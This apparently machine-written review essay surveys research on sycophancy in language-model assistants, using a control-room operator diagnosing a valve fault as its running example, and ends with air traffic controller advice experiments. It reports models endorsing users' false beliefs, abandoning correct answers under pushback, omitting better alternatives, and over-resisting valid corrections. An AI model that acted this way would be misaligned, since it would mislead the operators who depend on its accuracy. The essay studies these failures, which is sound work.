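Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) have since questioned, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, how much of this has to do with the user's approval. They added a false claim to factual questions and varied its supposed source. Models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source such as an expert or a reference work. Whether the prompt said that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would made little difference. They conclude that the model is revising its answer in the light of new information, which is generally useful, but giving too much weight to the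 user's bare assertion. Northeastern University's earlier *The AI industry has a problem* similarly describes how four older models overcorrected towards a user's stated judgement.

The two accounts are compatible, because preference training could teach a model to give too much weight to what users assert, whoever will read the answer. The updating account also implies that a control-room operator who writes that the day-shift engineer has already checked the valve may sway an assistant more than one who writes only that they think the valve is shut, even if the engineer checked a different valve.

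### Four ways to side with a wrong diagnosis

Suppose an operator writes that the relief valve is shut, so the falling pressure must come from a bad transmitter, and then asks how to switch to the backup channel. The valve is actually open, and the assistant has a reading that shows the pipe downstream is hot. The assistant can side with the operator's wrong diagnosis in four ways.

It can *endorse the false belief*, by replying that the transmitter has probably failed and then giving the steps.

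A language model can abandon a correct answer under pushback. For example, an assistant says that a hot pipe points to an open valve. The operator disagrees and asks whether it is sure. The assistant then apologises and blames the transmitter, although nobody has supplied a new reading.

It can *omit the better alternative*. The assistant explains correctly how to switch channels and never claims that the transmitter has failed. But it doesn't mention the hot pipe or suggest closing the block valve, which would have little downside.

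The assistant can also *adopt the operator's framing* by treating the falling pressure reading as an instrument problem throughout its reply. It may offer several explanations, including a blocked sensing line, a bad power supply and a drifting calibration, but all of them assume that the reading is wrong.

Researchers have measured these behaviours very unevenly. Endorsement and abandonment are easy to count when a question has a right answer. Omission is harder to measure because every sentence in the reply can be true, and a test that records only a yes, a no or an option letter misses it. In their RLHF paper, Shapira and colleagues note a similar difficulty with selective framing, which is hard to tell apart from neutrality. A model could therefore do well on most published tests and still explain the backup channel without mentioning the valve.

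### How often current models give way

In their study of updating, Shapira and colleagues gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Opus 5 switched to the answer the user suggested 21 percent of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. On half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user suggested the right answer, so these figures measure how easily a user moves the model, not how often a user misleads it. The wrong suggestions were also deliberately plausible. Even so, the rates for two models from the same company and generation differ almost fourfold, so a single figure for "language models" is of little use to a plant choosing one.

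The test closest to a workplace instruction gave similarly mixed results. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with flawed managerial directives. Some models challenged the flawed assumptions, while others tended to comply.

The most detailed measurements of models abandoning answers under pushback come from small open models. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had four of them answer multiple-choice questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and recorded the final answer. The result depended on the maximum length of the model's reply. With a limit of 96 tokens (fragments of words), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4 percent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With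 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6 percent and corrected 43.2 percent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A control room that restricts its assistant to one-line replies for speed may lose most of those corrections.

Whether pushback helps overall depends on how often the model was right in the first place. If it was right with probability *a*, corrects wrong answers at rate *c* and abandons right ones at rate *k*, then

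change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

and pushback helps only while *a* is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B's longer replies that threshold is 76 percent. An assistant that was right 95 percent of the time and had the same two rates would lose about 11 points of accuracy whenever operators routinely asked if it was sure. A real assistant with that accuracy would probably hold its right answers better. On an easier set of questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6 percent of them, and the threshold rose to 93 percent. But an assistant good enough for a control room has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to repair, and confidence did not fully protect them. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3 percent of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90 percent.

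### The operator's wording

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has run the most systematic experiment on prompt wording. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They also rewrote each one as ten statements. Each statement was a plain claim, a belief ("I believe that…") or a conviction ("I am convinced that…"), with beliefs and convictions attributed to either "I" or "the user". Five of the ten were affirmative and five negative. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 questions and statements ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded every answer from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and three related faults.

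Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements making the same claim scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the statements, the regression estimates (on a log-odds scale, where higher means more sycophantic) were −0.14 for plain statements, 0.72 for beliefs ("I believe") and 0.82 for convictions ("I am convinced"). Almost all of the increase comes between the plain statement and the belief, although Dubois and colleagues describe a steady rise with certainty. An operator who reports a valve position as a belief may therefore get nearly as much deference as one who insists on it. First-person wording scored 0.88 on the same scale, against 0.66 for "the user".

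Parikh's results further complicate the role of certainty. He asked 106 models, released over about four years, to answer only yes or no about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to take a job. When the user asked whether an option was the better choice, models said yes 48 percent of the time. When the user stated that it was, they said yes 41 percent of the time if the statement ended with "right?" and 68 percent if it ended with "maybe?" Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?" Part of the gap may arise because models read "maybe?" as asking whether the option *might* be better, which they can affirm for both options, but a gap of about 21 points remained with wording that limits this reading.

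Many newer models have apparently become resistant to "right?" in particular. Compared with the neutral question, the word lowered agreement by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. But when users wrote that they had already settled on an option and then asked whether it was better, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less when the question used "right?" and 48 points more when the user had already settled on the option.

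Both studies suggest that telling a model somebody holds a view affects its answers more than how strongly they hold it. Neither used questions with a right answer, so they don't show how much the same wording would change the answers of a model that had a temperature reading to rely on.

### Long conversations and stored profiles

Operators would use an assistant over whole shifts, and it might keep notes on them between shifts. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), at MIT and Penn State, studied the effects of both long use and stored notes in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot for their ordinary queries, 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be at fault. They counted a reply as sycophantic only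 if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short "memory profile" of the student that a model had extracted from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no background | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
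| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile raised sycophancy much more than the whole conversation it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction may matter more than the information. If so, a plant could keep the memory feature and change the instruction. Unrelated conversations, with nothing about the student in them, also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

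The same study is one of the few to measure framing. The students rated how closely two models' explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Conversation history alone made no significant difference, but when a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views on a four-point scale. A plant assistant could similarly learn, for example, that a particular operator tends to suspect the instruments first.

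Repeated pressure within a conversation is a separate risk. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) counted how many turns a user needed to get each of 17 models to agree. Preference-based tuning made models yield more readily, while larger models and those trained to reason at length were more resistant.

### Turning the statement into a question

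Because questions drew so little sycophancy, Dubois and colleagues tried converting the user's statements into questions before the model answered. In the one-step version, a single model rewrote the statement as a question and then answered it. For example, "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" became "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" In the two-step version, one model wrote the question and a second answered it without seeing the original statement. A third condition told the model to repeat the statement and respond "without being sycophantic". A control condition kept the same layout but gave no instruction against sycophancy. Each condition produced 1,760 answers per model.

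| Condition | Estimated sycophancy (log-odds scale) | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.13 | 1 |
| "Without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| One-step question | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Two-step question | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Both the one-step and two-step versions beat the direct instruction, and the two-step version cut the odds of a higher score by about four-fifths. Changing "I" to "the user" had a much smaller effect and did worse than the direct instruction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a shorter summary for general readers, advises developers to add the one-step instruction to a model's standing instructions, and users to ask questions instead of stating beliefs.

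The two graders differed almost as much as the best remedy reduced sycophancy. Sonnet 4.5 scored sycophancy 1.44 points higher than GPT-5 did on the same scale, while the two-step question lowered it by 1.68. The conditions can still be compared because both graders scored all of them, but the absolute levels mean little. The exchanges were also synthetic and single-turn, and they had no right answers, so the experiment could not show whether the replies became more accurate.

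For a control room, the more awkward limit is in the instruction itself, which tells the model to repeat unchanged any input that is already a question. An operator who asks "How do I switch to the backup channel now that the transmitter has failed?" has asked a question with the wrong diagnosis inside it. The conversion would leave the diagnosis in place, so it seems better suited to endorsement than to framing. A plant would need a rewriting step that separates the diagnosis from the request and turns each into its own question. (Keeping the operator's view from the assistant altogether is a matter of team procedure, which a later section covers.)

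### Models that resist too much

Developers can also intervene in training. In their RLHF paper, Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the score of any answer that agrees with a false statement by just enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the example with the 60 percent preference, this penalty would be 0.41 points, and the model would return to its starting rate of agreeing with mistakes 20 percent of the time. The penalty would not reduce agreement below that rate, and the method requires the developer to know during training which statements are false and to detect agreement reliably.

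Cruder training can make a model resist all pushback, even when the operator is right. Suppose the assistant wrongly concludes that the relief valve is open, and the operator supplies a reading that shows it is shut. Such a model will keep objecting to the operator's correct judgement, which is a misleading challenge.

Training a model to resist unsupported pushback can also make it resist valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers on fact-checking questions when a user pushed back without evidence. The model then gave way 32.9 percentage points less often. But when it had started with a wrong answer and then received a note with sound evidence, it corrected itself 53.7 points less often, and 48.9 points less often when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. Training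 it both to resist unsupported pushback and to accept sound evidence worked much better on those questions, cutting unsupported yielding by 26.4 points without reducing justified corrections. This joint training was less dependable elsewhere, and with Qwen3-8B it failed to improve both behaviours on three of the four question sets. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that older open models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 percent of users' valid corrections.

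Current commercial models show a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues found that Opus 5 adopted suggestions from a credible source 27 percent of the time, only 6 points more often than suggestions from the user. Sonnet 5 adopted the credible source's suggestions 98 percent of the time, 20 points more often than the user's, but accepted most of both. Opus 5 therefore looks less sycophantic partly because it changes its answer less for anyone. An operator would have trouble persuading Opus 5 of a correct reading but little trouble persuading Sonnet 5 of a mistaken hunch. Instructions not to be sycophantic reduced the influence of credible sources as well as users.

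Sycophancy and the willingness to accept correct suggestions seem to share some internal mechanisms. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that they had selected only for their role in sycophancy. The models deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources. Lee found a similar trade-off when he altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it answered without reasoning. The rate at which the model abandoned right answers fell from 6.1 percent to zero, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers also fell, from 13.8 percent to 1.5 percent.

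Lee then tried applying the change only where a second program predicted that the model's first answer was right. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas perfect predictions would have raised it by 6.9. Much of the difficulty is therefore in telling when the model is right, which an assistant facing a confident operator has to do without being given the correct answer.

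## Experiments that compare agreeing and challenging assistants

A language model's habit of siding with the user matters in a control room only if it changes what operators believe or do. The cleanest way to test this is to give people the same task and vary only the assistant's stance. Several teams have run such experiments since 2025, all with students or members of the public. They disagree about how much harm an agreeable assistant does, largely because they compare it with different alternatives.

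### Novices with a wrong theory

In the experiment closest to fault diagnosis, *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to debug two machine-learning programs, one that predicted people's income and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each, such as a badly unbalanced dataset. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not fluent in it. They looked over the code and its performance figures, wrote down what they thought was wrong, and then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program with a chatbot's help. Each student used a more sycophantic chatbot on one program and a less sycophantic one on the other.

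Before either chatbot replied, a separate model with access to the solutions listed any misconceptions in the student's message, and both chatbots received this list. One chatbot had instructions to be sycophantic and tended to go along with the misconceptions. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected them. When a question contained no misconception, the two chatbots did not differ significantly in accuracy. The experiment had no neutral condition, and nobody worked without a chatbot.

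Bo and colleagues scored the students' repairs from 0, for the faulty program, to 100, for a fully repaired one. Students gained an average of 49 points with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5 with the more sycophantic one. The 5-point gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Individual results varied widely with both chatbots.

The students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their wrong beliefs moved significantly towards the truth with the less sycophantic chatbot but not with the more sycophantic one. Neither chatbot significantly changed initially correct beliefs. The ratings do not show belief amplification, because students did not become significantly surer of their wrong beliefs. Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but their data more directly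 show a failure to correct them.

Overreliance took up 47 percent of the students' workflow with the more sycophantic chatbot and 3 percent with the less sycophantic one. Part of this gap comes from how Bo and colleagues defined overreliance. They counted a stretch of work only if the chatbot had confirmed a misconception and the student then acted on it, so a chatbot that seldom confirms misconceptions will produce little overreliance by this definition. The more informative finding is that students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both to a similar degree, so they were no more cautious with the one that gave worse advice.

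Correction did not always work. One student thought that a model with only six input features could not be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data). The less sycophantic chatbot said that it was, but the student dismissed the suggestion and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because of it.

The less sycophantic chatbot was also given a list of misconceptions from a model that had the answers, which no plant assistant would have. The experiment therefore measures the value of well-informed correction. An assistant that has to work out from the gauges whether the operator is wrong would sometimes object to correct judgements, and the students' results give little indication of how much harm those objections would do.

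### Comparison with no assistant

Bo and colleagues had no participants work alone, so they could not tell how much of the 44-point gap arose because one chatbot did harm and how much because the other helped. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a condition with no chatbot. They recruited 1,510 American adults, who each completed ten of 30 decision tasks from economics, such as forecasting a company's earnings, estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger. After reading a task, participants said which of two ways they were leaning. For some tasks they then decided at once. For others they first spent up to four minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The default opening message told the chatbot which way the participant was leaning.

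Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It favoured the participant's leaning in 62 percent of the considerations it raised, compared with 77 percent for the version with the extra instruction.

Conlon and Schwardmann then measured the gap between the final choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, while the more sycophantic version left it about the same. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 percent expected the gap to widen, as it would if chatbots simply reinforced first judgements. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who worked alone, and were more certain of their answers.

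An agreeable assistant can therefore still help if it mentions things the person has overlooked. This probably explains much of the difference from the debugging experiment, where the sycophantic chatbot was instructed to endorse the mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on people's choices better than agreement did, and that flattery was the weakest predictor of the three. Batista and Griffiths found that examples chosen to fit a person's theory raised confidence without any flattery. A plant would probably achieve more by checking which readings its assistant's replies leave out than by removing the compliments.

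However, a narrower gap does not by itself show that people were corrected, because the measure combines those who leaned the right way with those who leaned the wrong way. Moving towards the middle can make a person who had the right answer less accurate. The smaller errors suggest that the gains in accuracy outweighed the losses for this group. Operators who are nearly always right at the outset would have fewer errors to correct, and the same movement could make more of their answers worse.

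### Neutral and challenging assistants

Isolating the effect of agreement requires an assistant that neither agrees nor objects, because a comparison with no chatbot measures only the assistant's overall effect. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 American adults, for which the researchers built such an assistant. Four of the studies involved conversations about personal situations. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone. The sycophantic one affirmed the user's views. The neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and because language models tend to drift towards agreement, a second pass removed any validating language from its replies. Two of the studies added a challenging assistant, which was told in a hidden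 exchange at the start of each conversation to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning.

These studies measured certainty rather than accuracy, because questions about friendships or bad habits rarely have a correct answer. In one study, 391 people discussed a situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. The sycophantic one was rated 0.39 standard deviations higher for giving people confidence and clarity about what to do next, but not higher for practical advice or new perspectives. This is close to belief amplification, because people felt surer without thinking they had learned more.

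The effect on certainty was less clear in the longest study, which assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to none for three weeks. Each person with an assistant had 12 conversations. Many of the topics involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. Without the neutral assistant for comparison, the whole difference could have been attributed to flattery, when some of it may have come from the challenging assistant lowering people's certainty. However, participants reported stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic assistant's advice than on the advice of either of the others.

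*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared a sycophantic assistant with a non-sycophantic one in two earlier experiments on interpersonal conflicts, with 1,604 participants. The sycophantic assistant left people more confident in their own position and less willing to repair the relationship. But the baseline is uncertain here too because, as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the comparison does not show how either group would have decided without AI.

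In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 participants discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough, by a modest 0.26 standard deviations. If operators reacted the same way, an agreeable assistant could make them less inclined to raise a diagnosis with a colleague who might have noticed something else.

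Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the default version had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. The first test used factual questions on which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Final accuracy was 82 percent for the objective version, 60 percent for the default, 45 percent for the mildly sycophantic version and 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic one.

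Those large differences had little effect on what people decided or produced. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, each with one of the four versions. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, and the rate did not differ significantly between versions. Confidence fell in 14 percent of discussions with the objective version and 4 percent with the default, but the difference across all four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Another 198 people drafted emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback. Their emails improved by similar amounts whichever version they used.

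Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the email task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. An assistant that endorses every mistake does little damage if people make few serious ones. The debugging experiment gave a sycophantic assistant many more mistakes to endorse, because the researchers chose students who were likely to hold misconceptions and encouraged them to state their theories. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault may be more like those students than like someone writing about headphones.

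### Mistakes that come back as advice

An assistant can repeat a user's mistakes back to them without being instructed to be sycophantic. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) varied the training that users received, without manipulating GPT-4o's stance. Their 60 participants, aged 50 on average, had little experience with chatbots. In each of four survival tasks, participants ranked items by importance on their own, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The researchers compared the rankings with expert rankings that GPT-4o did not have.

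Participants' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 wrong items, meaning items that were not among the experts' top choices. For each additional wrong item in a participant's ranking, the assistant's recommendations contained about 0.25 more wrong items on average. When the assistant repeated a larger share of a participant's mistakes, its advice and the participant's final ranking were both worse. Repeating the participant's items in general did no such harm, since many of them were right.

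This is a correlation, and people who made a poor first ranking may also have asked less useful questions. A condition in which GPT-4o advised without seeing the ranking would have separated the two explanations. Koyuturk and colleagues also suggest that some of the repetition may have nothing to do with pleasing the user. Words already in a conversation become more likely to appear in a model's next reply, so an item the user has mentioned has an advantage over a better one that nobody has mentioned. Either way, an assistant may keep listing a fault that the operator has named and never list the real one.

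Halfway through, all participants watched a short video on AI literacy that warned them about sycophancy. One group then learned general prompting techniques, and the other learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for critical evaluation and request evidence. The specific training did not significantly reduce how often the assistant repeated wrong items, or improve final rankings. It did cut the odds that the assistant would put a wrong item in the same position as the participant had, by about three-quarters compared with the general training. This is a limited success, because reordering a list of suspected faults doesn't help if the actual fault is missing from it. Both groups had seen the warning, so the comparison cannot show whether the warning helped.

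### Agreement as a reason to trust

An operator can see immediately whether an assistant agrees but may wait hours or weeks to learn whether it was right, so agreement is a convenient way to judge an unfamiliar assistant. Lu and Yin (2021) studied people who judge a model by how often it agrees with them, and Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) studied psychologists who received triage advice that matched their own view.

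Judging by agreement is quite sensible when the assistant works independently. Suppose an operator is right with probability *p* on yes-or-no questions, and the assistant is independently right with probability *a*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Rate of agreement = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

For any operator who is right more than half the time, this agreement rate rises with the assistant's accuracy. An operator who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with a 60 percent accurate assistant on 54 percent of questions, with a 90 percent accurate one on 66 percent, and with a perfect one on 70 percent, so ranking these assistants by agreement also ranks them by accuracy.

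Agreement with the operator no longer ranks assistants by accuracy once one of them echoes the operator. If the 90 percent accurate assistant echoes the operator half the time, it agrees on 83 percent of questions and appears better than the perfect one. An assistant that always echoes appears best of all. When the operator is more skilled, agreement becomes a better guide to the accuracy of independent assistants but does little to expose an echo. An operator who is right 98 percent of the time will agree with a perfect assistant on 98 percent of questions and with a pure echo on 100 percent. Telling the two apart would take a long record, because they differ only on the 2 percent of questions that the operator gets wrong.

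The experiments suggest that agreement does win approval, up to a point.

| Experiment | Assistants compared | Participants' ratings or choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | More and less sycophantic | No significant difference in helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective, default and two sycophantic versions | Objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and below the default for trust; no significant difference between the default and the sycophantic versions |
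| Ibrahim and colleagues, final study | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging | 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default and more sycophantic | More sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable |

These results are easier to reconcile given that the default models are themselves sycophantic. People seem to prefer an ordinary chatbot's agreeableness to open challenge or strict neutrality, but making the chatbot more agreeable doesn't make them like it more and may put them off. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. The pattern is tentative because the tasks differed and tone may explain some of it. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or the way it expressed it.

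The 500 participants in the final study by Ibrahim and colleagues also gave reasons for their choice. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging assistant more often cited its objectivity. A plant that chose its assistant by asking operators which one they liked working with could reject the one most likely to catch an error.

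An assistant may not need to flatter users to have these effects. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Sun and Wang (2026) found that agreement without flattery increased trust in a chatbot that discussed autonomous vehicles, while people's attitudes to the vehicles hardly changed. An assistant in a plant would probably also agree without flattery, so its users couldn't rely on a flattering tone as a warning sign.

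People sometimes prefer an adviser that disagrees with their decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose an AI adviser to consult about a dilemma. Forty percent picked one that shared their values but recommended the other option, 31 percent picked one that matched both their values and their decision, and 29 percent picked one that matched only their decision. Operators may welcome an objection more when it starts from something they already care about, such as keeping the reactor core covered with coolant.

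Whether people can tell when an assistant is echoing them seems to depend on how researchers ask. In the debugging experiment, only 7 of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy. Some attributed the difference to their own prompting or knowledge. But participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. These participants were answering a questionnaire designed to measure sycophancy, whereas the students had been busy with a difficult problem, as an operator dealing with a fault would be.

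### From lay participants to operators

Licensed operators know far more about their plants than the students knew about machine learning, so they should have fewer misconceptions for an assistant to echo. But expertise does not necessarily protect people when an error occurs.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and chose two AI systems to work with in each game. On the bonus questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw each system's answer, confidence and explanation before making a final decision that counted for points. When the players' first answer was wrong and one of the two systems agreed with it, underreliance on correct AI suggestions rose to 64.5 percent. The strongest teams were particularly susceptible to this.

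Gor and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence among experts. A more charitable explanation is that a strong team's answers are usually right, so when an AI system agrees with one, the answer is very probably correct, and keeping it is a good policy that fails on the team's rare mistakes. The systems were also answering the question itself and had no instructions to flatter the team, so their agreement was some evidence that the answer was right. Misleading advice did less damage in the tournament, and Gor and colleagues put overreliance at only 1.7 percent.

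Feedback may not be enough to expose bad advice. Laboratory studies often provide plenty of it, and in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) participants learned the correct answer after every trial. The trivia teams' inaccuracies fell from 28 to 18 percent over successive bonus rounds, which suggests that practice helped. But the debugging students could see the program's performance figures, and with the sycophantic chatbot they still made almost no progress. The researchers deliberately did not tell the students which figure mattered most, so they had to interpret the numbers, as operators routinely do with gauges. Serious faults are also rare, so an operator could use an assistant for years before finding out how it behaves when the operator is wrong about one.

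None of the stance experiments varied accountability or time pressure. The debugging students received a gift card worth 25 Canadian dollars, and many of the economic tasks paid bonuses of a few dollars. Operators answer for their decisions to a regulator and to their colleagues. This could make them check an assistant's claims more carefully, or it could make the assistant's agreement more attractive, because they can later point out that it agreed. The economic tasks allowed at most four minutes of conversation, and the debugging sessions lasted up to 15 minutes. These durations are realistic for some plant events, but neither experiment gave participants a problem that would get worse during the conversation.

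Most of this research applies even less to crews, because nearly all the participants worked alone. The trivia teams are the exception. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) also summarizes work in which an AI devil's advocate improved group decisions in some conditions. But a control-room crew has a hierarchy and assigned duties that a trivia team lacks. If the assistant agrees with the shift supervisor, a junior operator with doubts has to contradict both. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) simulates how authority and silence lead nuclear crews into error, but language models play all the operators. Because these models have their own tendency to defer, the simulation can suggest what to test on human crews but cannot replace those tests.

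Studies closer to plant operation have addressed different questions. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compared people with and without an AI system in a simulated control room for formaldehyde production. The system suggested controller settings, but the experiment did not vary whether its suggestions agreed with the person's own judgement. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), researchers connected GPT-4o to a reactor testbed and assessed its answers. The model cited readings correctly, flagged inconsistent sensors and asked for more information when a situation was ambiguous. These abilities are useful in an assistant that may need to object, but the researchers assessed the model's replies, not what operators did with them.

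A search of preprints found no simulator experiment that gave licensed operators or pilots both an echoing and a challenging language-model assistant. The search did not cover aviation journals or reports from the reactor-simulator laboratory at Halden in Norway, so such an experiment may exist. An experiment useful for control rooms would have to include scenarios in which the assistant objects to a crew's correct first diagnosis. The experiments with lay participants provide almost no evidence on that case, and a competent crew would encounter it far more often than the useful challenge that the debugging students received.

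## Air traffic controllers and advice that matches their own solutions

Researchers have tested echoing on professional air traffic controllers, although not with a language model. In European experiments, controllers received replays of their own earlier solutions, presented as a computer's advice. Controllers had been rejecting automated advice for years, and the researchers wanted to know whether they would accept it more readily if it looked like their own work.

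### Problems with several right answers

An en-route controller directs aircraft cruising between airports. Two aircraft are in conflict if their current courses would bring them within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. The controller must notice the conflict in time (conflict detection) and then change the heading, speed or altitude of at least one aircraft (conflict resolution). Cockpit collision-avoidance alerts, which a later section covers, are a last resort.

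Whether two aircraft are in conflict has a right answer, but there are often several right ways to resolve the conflict. Suppose two similar aircraft are approaching the same point at right angles. The controller can turn either one behind the other, turn one ahead, or turn both slightly. Under international right-of-way rules, the aircraft that has the other on its right should give way. But Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, notes that controllers often prefer to turn one aircraft behind the other without considering the rule, because this solution needs little further monitoring. Other controllers turn both slightly so that the aircraft share the detour.

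Designers' algorithms usually picked the one solution that minimised a measure such as extra distance or fuel, and controllers did not always want it. Westin describes a conflict-detection aid, the User Request Evaluation Tool, whose advice often arrived after controllers had spotted the conflict. They instead used the tool to amend routes and replace flight strips. The European agency Eurocontrol tried to match advice more closely to controllers' preferences with its Controller Resolution Assistant, which was meant to offer a ranked list of solutions based on what groups of controllers had done before.

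Kirwan and Flynn, whom Westin cites, considered the benefits and drawbacks of basing advice on controllers' own strategies. Controllers would quickly understand advice that resembled their own solutions, and might find it easier to tell when the system had failed. But the advice might offer them nothing new, and it would contain the same mistakes as their strategies.

Westin and his colleagues went further and considered matching advice to each individual controller. They defined *strategic conformance* as the degree to which an automated solution matches the way the operator would have solved the problem. They expected it to matter most when a system was new, because controllers learn to trust a system by using it but may refuse to use one they don't yet trust. Familiar advice could make them willing to start.

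### Replays in disguise

Researchers on the MUFASA project had no algorithm that could imitate an individual controller, so they recorded controllers' solutions and played them back. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. Twelve worked en-route positions, three were en-route trainees near the end of their training, and one worked in a tower. The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios, on a simulator that ran at four times real time and allowed only heading and speed changes.

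About two weeks later, the controllers worked through the same scenarios with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its suggestions were the controller's own earlier solution to that conflict, and half were a colleague's different solution. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and could implement their own solution if they rejected it. The researchers had rotated the airspace and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said in interviews afterwards that they had not recognised the replays.

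| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement rating (standard deviations from the controller's average) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
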